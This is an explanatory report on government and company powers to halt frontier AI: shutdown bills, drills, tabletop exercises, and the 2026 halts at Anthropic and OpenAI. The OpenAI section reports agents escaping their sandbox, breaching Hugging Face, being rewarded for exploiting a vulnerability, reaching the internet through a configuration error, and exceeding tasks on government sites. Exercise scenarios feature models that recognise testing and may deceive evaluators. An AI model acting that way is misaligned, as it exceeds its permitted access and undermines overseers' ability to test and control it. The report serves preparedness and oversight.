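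Paul worried that an open-ended duty could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. Paul's objection is partly that the duty is loosely defined, and thresholds like those in H.R. 9917 would answer much of it. A harder problem is that Kennedy's button would leave the decision to the company, so even a perfect drill would show only that the company could stop its model if it wanted to. The button would add little when the company doubts that anything is wrong or stands to lose too much by stopping, which is when officials most need an order.

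The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four others in July, would apply at an earlier stage than either bill. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Development presumably includes training, so the secretary could use this power to halt training while existing chatbots kept running.

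California published its own recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. Independent organisations would test the models for safety throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters reports that developers of large systems would also have to show they can shut their models down.

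That demonstration is the most important difference from H.R. 9917 for anyone who wants evidence in advance. How much it would prove depends on details lawmakers have yet to write. A company could stop a copy with no users, on a single machine, at a time it chose, and call this a demonstration. A stricter rule would let the auditor choose the time and the model and include copies that cloud providers host.

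The auditor's independence also matters. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, and that it license them, with the power to revoke the licence of any that lose their independence.

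Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could issue an emergency order only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of an AI model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

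| Proposal | Who would decide | When | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After a covered incident | Inference, users' access or the whole system |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | If the system becomes uncontrollable | The model |
| Frontier Act | Commerce secretary | When a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The company's AI development |
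| California's recommendations | State officials, if the company refuses to act | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of losing control | The model |

California's officials could act before any harm had occurred, but they would have to convince a judge about something that had not happened yet. H.R. 9917 allows action before harm only if the system has already misbehaved in one of the listed ways. Many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California, which should make it easy to serve an order on them, but much of their hardware is in other states, which would raise questions about how far the state's authority extends. No order to a developer, from any government, can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

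California has no such shutdown power now, and the recommendations bind nobody until the legislature acts. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but that statement did not endorse a power to shut down its models. Critics of such laws worry that a mandatory switch would create false assurance.

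### Exercising the law without stopping anything

#### Orders written in advance

Officials can write most of a halt order before they need it, leaving blanks for the model, the incident and the date. Drafting the order tests whether it has a legal basis, because the lawyers have to name the statute they are relying on. If American lawyers cannot name one for a model developed in the United States, they will have found a gap in the government's powers after a few days' work.

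Once the order is drafted, the organisers could also give it to five engineers at the company and ask each of them, separately, to list what they would switch off. One may include the versions that customers have adapted, another may include the training run for the next model, and a third may plan to delete stored copies that the drafters meant to preserve. If the lists differ, the order is ambiguous, and the drafters can correct it before it is needed. The organisers should then repeat the exercise with new engineers, since the original five now know what the drafters meant.

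A well-drafted template for a halt order does not show that the facts of a real crisis will fit it or that a minister will sign it.

#### Timed delivery

Goryachev reports that companies most often ask him who may turn off an agent that misbehaves at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, and how long that takes. A government can ask the same about its own halt orders. Under H.R. 9917, officials would have to establish that an incident had occurred, consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, obtain a signature and reach the company. In a timed exercise, someone starts this sequence at a random hour with a document clearly marked as a test, and observers record when each person answers. The exercise ends when a named employee of the company has read the order, confirmed that it is genuine and explained which commands would carry it out.

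A few of the messages should be forgeries. A company that obeys any official-looking email gives hackers, or a misbehaving AI system, an easy way to shut down competitors' services or safety monitoring. The observers would count the real orders the company rejected and the forged ones it accepted. The company should know that forgeries are possible but not when to expect them.

One successful delivery is weak evidence that halt orders will reliably arrive on time. Even if 20 randomly timed orders all arrive within the limit, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, because at that rate all 20 would still arrive on time about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Each trial takes few resources, so running one every week or two would be reasonable.

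Delivering an order faster may also save little time if the company is slow to report the incident. H.R. 9917 would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the company uses all 15 days and officials then need eight hours to issue and deliver an order, the order arrives 368 hours after the company became aware. Halving the officials' time would shorten that delay by about 1%. California's report proposes cutting the state's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, which would reduce the total in this example to 56 hours.

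These exercises barely test whether recipients would obey a halt order. A recipient who knows that nothing will be switched off has no reason to call the company's lawyers, ask for the evidence or delay. Organisers can learn a little about how recipients would respond to a real order by having the lawyers take part and note each point at which they would have asked for more time.

#### Mock court review

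In a mock review, retired judges hear a challenge to the draft order, with experienced litigators arguing each side. To make the company's case as strong as possible, the organisers should hire lawyers who usually represent technology companies. They should also allow for challenges from customers, since the plaintiffs in *Marland v. Trump* were people who made videos for TikTok, not the company that owned it.

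The judges should see only the evidence that officials would have had at the time. The organisers could prepare three files on the same invented incident, showing what officials knew two hours, one day and one week after the first alarm. If the judges uphold the order only on the one-week file, the legal power may be adequate for a moratorium but is nearly useless for an emergency shutdown. Legislators could then lower the standard of proof for a very short order and raise it for every extension.

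Several judges should read each file separately, because a single ruling may reflect one person's views. Even with ten judges, the vote would be an imprecise guide. If seven uphold the order, the share of similar judges who would do so could be from about 35% to 93%. The judges' arguments are therefore likely to be more useful than their votes. For example, if all ten ask where the statute mentions training, they have identified a defect that a legislature can fix.

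A mock court does not face requests from hospitals to restore a service, or the risk that a higher court will overrule it. Its rulings are also not binding, so a company could lose badly in the exercise and still have a good chance of winning with the same argument before a real judge.

#### Small orders with real force

A legislature could let regulators issue binding test orders and fine companies that refuse them. The regulator might order a company to suspend one dummy account within an hour, or to slow its service by 1% for ten minutes. This would test the statute, the signing and delivery of the order, and the company's response together. A company that thought the power unlawful would also have a reason to challenge it before a crisis, and a court's ruling on that challenge would be better evidence of whether the power is lawful than rulings in mock cases.

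If a company obeyed a test order to suspend a dummy account, that would be little evidence that it would give up its main source of income for a month. Obeying the test order costs almost nothing, so even a company that intended to resist a real halt would comply. A refusal would be far more informative, because a company that will not suspend a dummy account when the law requires it can't be counted on to cooperate in an emergency.

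#### Agreements that lie dormant

Governments that do not want a halt now could still agree on the terms of one. They would negotiate the limits, inspections and triggers, then leave the agreement inactive until the parties chose to start it. This is the international version of the order with blanks. Like MIRI's Off Switch, it would not commit anyone to a halt, but the parties would already have done the months of bargaining that they might not have time for in a crisis.

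The parties could rehearse the activation every year. One would send a notice marked as an exercise, and each government would reply with the domestic law it would use, the official who would sign the order and the number of days it would need. The longest delay matters most. If three countries could bind their companies in 2, 9 and 60 days, companies in the slowest country could go on training for 58 days after those in the fastest had stopped, and halted work could move there in the meantime. The replies would also expose a common legal gap. In Britain, and often in the United States, a treaty does not by itself give officials power over a private company, so a government could activate the agreement in good faith and still be unable to lawfully order its companies to stop.

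The officials who answer an exercise notice can say they would comply without having to do so. Their successors might refuse to activate the agreement, or might activate it but enforce it only against foreign rivals. An annual rehearsal would at least show when a government had stopped answering or had let the necessary domestic law lapse, and the other parties would then know not to rely on that government.

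## Running a tabletop exercise and reading its results

A tabletop exercise has the same weakness as an annual exercise notice between governments, because the players can promise a halt without carrying one out. But it puts the people who would have to agree to a halt in one room and makes them decide with incomplete information and a deadline. Officials who have each approved a halt plan may find within an hour that they disagree about when to use it.

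### Building the exercise

Organisers should start with the question they want the exercise to answer. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* and recommend settling on one main aim early, because the choice of players, scenario and measurements depends on it. Most of the exercises they reviewed had several aims. The question should be specific enough for organisers to work out whom to invite and what observers should write down, such as "Can this group decide within 90 minutes whether to stop Model M, and name the people who would stop it?" rather than "Are we ready for an AI emergency?"

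The players should be the people who would make the decisions, or their deputies. To identify them, organisers can list every decision in the scenario and the post that would take it. Chambers and colleagues found that when an organisation is missing, the others tend to make wrong assumptions about what it can do. In an AI exercise, the cloud companies' engineers are probably the easiest to forget. Without them, a minister can propose suspending an account and nobody present will know whether the provider could find it.

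*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggests building a scenario by choosing a threat and describing a plausible situation, then asking how the government would detect and respond to it and where the gaps are. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company uses a new model to automate much of its own research because it fears that a less careful competitor will do so first. Tests show that the model has dangerous capabilities, but it can recognise when it is being tested, and the evaluators doubt they could tell if it were deceiving them. Some worried employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. This scenario would suit an exercise about a halt because the players would have to decide whether to order one without conclusive evidence.

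The facilitator then releases new information at set times. Twenty minutes in, the players might learn that the model has copied some files to an outside server, and at 45 minutes a hospital group might ask them not to cut its service. Each release should come with a question that forces a decision. Chambers and colleagues give the example of asking whether schools should close at this point, and the equivalent in a shutdown drill is "Do you order the halt now, on this evidence?" If the aim is to assess the group, the facilitator should say little, since a prompt can give the players the answer they were supposed to find.

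Observers should record what the players decide, when, and on whose authority. They should also list every claim the group relied on without checking, such as "the provider will cut them off", so that later live tests can check them. Chambers and colleagues describe holding one debrief immediately and another a few weeks later, when people have had time to reflect. The written report should then name someone to fix each fault and set a deadline.

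The evidence for this advice is fairly thin. Only six of the 15 studies reported enough about their methods to meet more than half of the review's quality criteria, and much of the advice comes from people describing exercises they designed themselves.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though definitions vary. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025.

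The players took the roles of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security advisor, and notetakers recorded the discussion. Each run took two hours and required no preparation, so that RAND could repeat the exercise with many kinds of people. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts.

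In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The attack hit vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The second turn is set a week later, when the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

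In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that the agents might control, but doubted that the United States could do it on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or how to shut those down without stopping everything else. The government would need help from the many companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some players wanted physical switches built into the machines in case the agents had taken over the software. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks needed to coordinate a response, which would stop a halt order from reaching the people who had to carry it out.

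These doubts also came up in the run where all 11 players were current or former officials, so the analysts' lack of inside knowledge does not explain them. They are worth taking seriously, but they are opinions about a capability that nobody in the exercise tried to use, and they mostly concern robots, vehicles and infrastructure. The players listed isolating compromised data centres among the steps worth taking whoever was behind the attack, but a discussion could not establish whether anyone was able to do it.

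Players struggled to choose a response because they were unsure who the attacker was. They saw the attack as an act of war if China was responsible and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan, but if an AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They thought these responses were incompatible, so an international halt might have to wait until investigators had identified the attacker. In every run, at least some players also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require more AI, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it during the crisis. A government that took this view would probably exempt its own defensive projects from a halt, and its rivals would have good reason to do the same.

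RAND wrote both turns in advance, so no decision in the first could prevent the disaster in the second. The exercise could therefore show what players wanted to do, but not whether acting a week earlier would have helped. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so differences between the groups are hard to interpret.

### A government's own model as the problem

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had funded the developer of a fictional model, FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing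 model appeared with equal capabilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it.

Shamir and colleagues count six issues that dominated the discussions, though their summary lists seven:

- when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine problem and become a national crisis;
- how to act against a company the state had backed, which meant admitting a failure and accepting the political and economic cost;
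- how to manage the risk when nobody could reliably measure what the model was capable of;
- how to prevent misuse of the open-weight model;
- how to protect critical infrastructure, with proposals ranging from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on vulnerable systems;
- how to use the attention and money that a crisis brings to make lasting improvements;
- whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

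The closest the players came to a halt was the proposal to restrict access to FlowGPT. They had no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing and depended on the developer's possibly biased account of the risks. The exercise did not establish whether the developer could have cut off the criminals if it had agreed to. That hardly mattered in the second turn, because a government can't stop an open-weight model by pressuring one company.

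The American players mainly doubted that they could carry out a shutdown, while the European players had trouble deciding whether the situation called for drastic action at all. Each group got stuck roughly where its scenario was hardest, so these results don't show a difference between the American and European governments. RAND's American scenario opened with 26 deaths, which settled the question of whether there was a crisis. The European one presented a rising number of crimes committed with a model that the players' own government had promoted.

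### Exercises that did not rehearse a halt

In April 2025 a think tank ran a simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how players representing the CIA, the State Department, China and others received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later they received signs of foreign interference and reports that China might have developed AGI. The teams discussed ways to contain the danger, but the published account mentions no attempt to halt anything. One attendee, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and that no plan could cover them all. His remark is weak evidence of how prepared the government was, because he might not have known about secret plans.

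The US government's cyber defence agency, CISA, has run two tabletop exercises with AI companies, other federal bodies and foreign partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, they examined how participants would share information and respond together to security incidents involving AI systems. The second exercise tested a draft playbook for doing so. Halting AI was not among the stated objectives, so the exercises provide no direct evidence about it. But a halt order would have to pass between many of the same organisations, so somebody planning a halt exercise could start from CISA's list of participants.

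AI companies have held exercises of their own. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately preparing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. According to NDTV's summary of the report, *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, the executives had in mind a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water, perhaps after a swarm of agents escaped from a company's test environment. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said it did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Ya Libnan's reprint of the Axios report, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026).

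In these scenarios, the planners assumed that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down after a disaster but would face serious obstacles, including a Congress that understands little about AI, an economy that depends on building data centres, and the many open-weight models already in circulation. The companies' preparations focused on educating members of Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* also describes planning for how Congress would react. None of these accounts mentions a company rehearsing how it would carry out an order to stop.

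The companies may have rehearsed that without telling anyone. Still, their forecast that a shutdown would run into trouble deserves some suspicion, because they would lose money if it succeeded and can influence whether it does. Open-weight models are a real obstacle, regardless of who points it out. The companies' expectation that Congress will not understand the issue well enough is more awkward, because they plan to advise Congress.

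### What the players' answers can show

A tabletop exercise is best at exposing faults in the decision to order a shutdown. The facilitator can find missing authority by asking who would sign the order and under which law. Players should write their answers separately before anyone speaks, or the most confident person will answer for the group. The facilitator can find unknown contacts by asking for the name and telephone number of whoever would receive the order at each cloud company. Calling those numbers afterwards takes ten minutes and adds a component test to the discussion.

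Written answers are also the best way to reveal disagreement about thresholds. The organisers could describe five situations with steadily stronger evidence of danger and ask each player to mark the first that would justify a halt. If the answers range from the second to the fifth, the group has no shared threshold, even if everyone later agrees with the minister. The organisers can then ask what further evidence would persuade the more reluctant players to support a halt, and whether anyone could obtain it in time.

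Failures in a tabletop exercise are usually more informative than successes. If a dozen officials who would handle a real crisis cannot say who would contact the cloud companies, they probably would not know during a real one either. If one of them does name someone, that person may still be on holiday or refuse when the crisis comes. A failure is less informative when the players are stand-ins, because the real decision-makers may know things that the players do not.

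A tabletop exercise cannot measure time to effect, because no machines are actually shut down. A player may say that the machines would be off within an hour, but that is only an estimate, and the facilitator can skip a week between turns. The exercise also cannot show that a company would obey a real order, and neither can a timed delivery of test orders. It cannot measure hold time either, because the pressure to restart builds over days, as customers complain and lawyers file challenges, and the exercise lasts only an afternoon. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, note that exercises in which staff carry out their tasks under realistic pressure have exposed errors that discussions missed.

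### Whether exercises improve later performance

No study has examined whether AI exercises improve responses to AI emergencies. The nearest evidence comes from medicine and disaster planning, and it mostly covers what participants thought or learned. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 suitable studies of tabletop exercises for incidents with many casualties.

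| What the researchers measured | Studies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Participants' reactions to the exercise | 10 |
| What participants learned | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Behaviour afterwards | 2 |
| Results for the organisation or its patients | 3 |

Some studies measured several of these. A drill designer would care most about the last two rows, which draw on only three separate studies.

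One of the three is Skryabina and colleagues' study of the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people on 22 May 2017. Two months earlier, 108 health staff in the region, mainly commanders, had attended a tabletop exercise on a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. A week later, a second exercise tested the plan in real time, with simulated casualties from a bombing and a gun attack at Manchester airport. Staff who had taken part in either exercise felt better prepared for the real attack than those who had not, and said they had followed the plans they had recently practised.

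Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. That seems too generous, because the study relies on 86 survey responses and 21 interviews in which volunteers described their own experience months later. Experienced commanders might have felt better prepared even without an exercise. The survey also grouped the two exercises, so it cannot show the effect of the tabletop alone.

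A drill in the same city exposed problems that recurred in a real attack. In May 2016 the emergency services rehearsed a terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre. The police officer in charge of the early response was overwhelmed, and the public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing called this a "significant missed opportunity" to plan better, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*. Firefighters arrived an hour and a half late in the rehearsal. When the arena was bombed a year later, they took more than two hours to arrive, as The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reported, and the duty officer again had too much to do. Greater Manchester Police admitted that it "did not act upon learning from previous exercises".

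The 2016 exercise worked very well as a test. It predicted two specific failures a year ahead, but nobody corrected them, so people still suffered from both. Holding an AI exercise is therefore weak evidence that a government is ready. Evidence that it fixed the faults is much better, and the organisers can get some by giving new players the same problem six months later.

*Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (2023) covered 29 papers and judged exercises an excellent way to improve planning, but called for more rigorous evaluation. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (2014), countries that had held exercises together reported a better response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. But participants gave exercises their lowest rating for identifying important gaps, and finding such gaps is one of the main reasons to hold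 an exercise on halting AI.

Practice can also prepare people for the wrong emergency. Many countries rehearsed for an influenza pandemic before COVID-19, and *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* suggests that this may have shaped officials' expectations and left them less ready for a different virus. Governments that rehearse only for a rogue agent in one company's data centre could make the same mistake, so it would be sensible to vary the cause of the crisis and the kind of halt it requires across exercises.

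### Two versions of one scenario

Whoever writes a scenario decides whether a halt works, and that decision can determine what the exercise seems to show. Both versions of the invented example below begin with the same alarm and use a rule that OpenAI has adopted, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Under that rule, when monitoring flags an agent as dangerous, the staff on duty must pause it unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

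| Time in the story | Execution taken for granted | Execution fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | Players hear that the shutdown worked in last month's test | Players hear that nobody has tested the shutdown |
| 30 minutes after the alarm | The company pauses the agent | The person on duty is unsure and is still trying to reach a manager |
| 2 hours | Players may order a halt of every copy of the model | Players may order a halt of every copy of the model |
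| 4 hours, if they order it | All three cloud companies confirm that they have stopped | Two confirm; the third cannot find the account |
| 3 days | Hospitals ask for their service back | A copy is running again, and the minister learns of it from a journalist |
| What players must work out | How long to keep the halt going, and what would justify ending it | Whom to call next, and whether to cut the network or the power |

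The first version is suited to testing whether players would order a halt that they believe would work. If they refuse, better switches will not solve the problem. This version also leaves time to discuss issues such as compensation and the conditions for a restart, which a more chaotic exercise would never reach. However, players and readers of the report may conclude that the cloud companies really would confirm within two hours, so the report should state prominently that the organisers assumed this.

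The second version tests whether the players have a fallback. The third company's failure to find the account is not evidence about real cloud companies, because the scenario writer invented it. The players' response is the useful result. They might have a second contact or know which network carriers to call, or they might spend the next hour waiting for the company to call back. A scenario with too many failures can teach players that ordering a halt is pointless.

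Running both versions with different groups would help separate the will to order a shutdown from the capacity to carry it out. Suppose organisers assign four groups at random to each version. All four groups that expect the shutdown to work order a halt, but only one of the others does. If the version made no difference, the same five groups would have ordered a halt however they were assigned. Of the 70 equally likely ways to divide the eight groups, 5 would put four of those five in the version where players expect the shutdown to work, so chance alone would produce a gap this large in that direction about 7% of the time. That result would be suggestive and worth checking with more groups. RAND has planned similar variations for later runs, in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. A run that gave players a working shutdown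 would show how much their doubts about it had affected their advice.

A third possibility is to let dice decide. The facilitator could roll once for whether the order arrives, once for whether the companies comply and once for whether the halt lasts, with a one in six chance of failure each time. At least one step would fail in about 42% of games (1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 0.42). Players could not guess the outcome from what they thought the author wanted. The odds would be guesses at first, but organisers could replace them with failure rates from live tests and real halts.

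## What the real halts of 2026 showed

Between June and October 2026, AI companies stopped some of their most advanced work on at least four occasions. Anthropic withdrew two models in June because of a US government order. OpenAI paused training and other work on its most capable models in July and again in September, and Anthropic suspended some of its testing and training over the summer. Although nobody planned these halts as drills, they provide evidence on what a drill would examine: who decided and on what authority, what stopped and how fast, what kept running, how long the halt lasted, and who allowed the restart.

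### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of the researchers' report.

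At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to block access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but didn't describe the concern, and officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the bypass.

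CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The same order might stop much less next time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls that check nationality. A company with those controls could obey the order and keep serving Americans. Officials who remember June as proof that export controls can take a model offline would then be relying on the absence of checks that companies have since added.

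The reported deadline for complying was 90 minutes, but neither of Anthropic's statements mentions it or says when the last user lost access. The first statement, dated 12 June, describes the company as already removing access. Even if Anthropic published it just before midnight in California, the company had decided to comply less than ten hours after the order arrived. That does not put an upper limit on the time to effect. Anthropic's servers presumably recorded the last request each model answered, so the company could supply the missing figure by publishing two timestamps.

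#### What users had left

All of Anthropic's other models, including the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did competitors' models. On 22 June, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Remains Suspended* (2026) advised businesses to plan for a longer absence and keep a fallback model ready. It also corrected an earlier version that had wrongly described Fable 5 as back on 18 June. Anthropic's statements don't include figures for how many customers switched to its older models, went to a competitor or waited.

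The halt did little to test what happens when people depend on a model and lose it. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but those people had had it for only three days. Few businesses could have rebuilt their operations around it in that time, and most could probably go back to whatever they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for two years would show much more about the pressure to restart.

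#### The terms of return

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The legal restriction lasted 18 days and Fable 5's absence about 19. Press reports rounded this to two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) or roughly three (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). According to The Next Web, the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

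Anthropic lists four commitments:

- giving the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security;
- telling officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards;
- providing staff and computing power for joint research;
- working towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Fable 5 passes all blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The directive had set out none of this, and Anthropic and the government worked out the conditions for a restart during the halt, which partly explains its length.

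Anthropic maintains that the danger was small. It says every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5. If that is right, the government withdrew one model while the capability it feared stayed on sale elsewhere. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but it says researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre also considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Even if the halt was a mistake, it is useful evidence about whether frontier AI could be halted. Officials acted within three days of the model's release, on evidence the developer disputed, and the developer complied.

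### OpenAI's two pauses

One weekend in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI's training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. In at least one earlier case, an agent received full credit for an answer it had copied by exploiting a vulnerability.

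On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service, which training jobs depended on. It also stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and then examined each workload before letting it resume.

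OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. If that hold began with the July shutdown, it lasted 39 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments were still on hold. OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them.

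No law or official required any of this. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders couldn't check it while it was in force. They also can't tell exactly what prompted it. OpenAI's announcement cites the Hugging Face attack and, separately, early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber risks.

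OpenAI has not said how long its staff took to carry out the July shutdown. The closest available figure is the 30-minute rule for flagged agents that it adopted afterwards. OpenAI also allows its monitoring system up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could continue for about an hour after the system first detected it, even if both targets were met.

#### Where the computing power went

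OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains the most useful measurements from any of these halts. On 7 August the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments, and many of its jobs had to stop until engineers could move them. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

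The overall effect can be calculated from these percentages. If *A* is Astra's share before the restriction and *B* is everything else, then 0.172*B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* was about 2.9 times as large as *A*. For every 100 chips working on Astra-class models, about 293 were working on others. A week later, about 41 were working on Astra-class models and 343 on others. The total fell from 393 to 384, or only about 2%.

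Whether the restriction succeeded depends on its purpose. If OpenAI wanted to keep a dangerous model out of insecure environments, it does not matter that researchers used the spare chips for something safer. If somebody had ordered the same restriction to slow AI progress in general, the shift to other models would have undone most of its effect. The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement-learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, and some of the growth in other work might have happened anyway. OpenAI thinks the figures are consistent with substitution, and says researchers described finding other uses for the chips.

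After the July shutdown, by contrast, OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. In July it had shut down a service that training jobs on all its models needed, whereas in August it restricted a single model and left the others free to use its chips. This is a small comparison within one company, but it suggests that a halt will hold better if it covers something every project needs, and that inspectors should measure total computing power as well as the amount used by the forbidden model.

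#### The September pause

In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and internal inference for its most capable models wherever they could use tools. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but 20 September fits better with The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes OpenAI as resuming on 1 October. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* says the pause came shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites.

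OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August under stricter requirements, and the September incident, in which another model reached the internet, came just over three weeks later. The requirements may have prevented something worse, but meeting them did not show that the research environment was secure.

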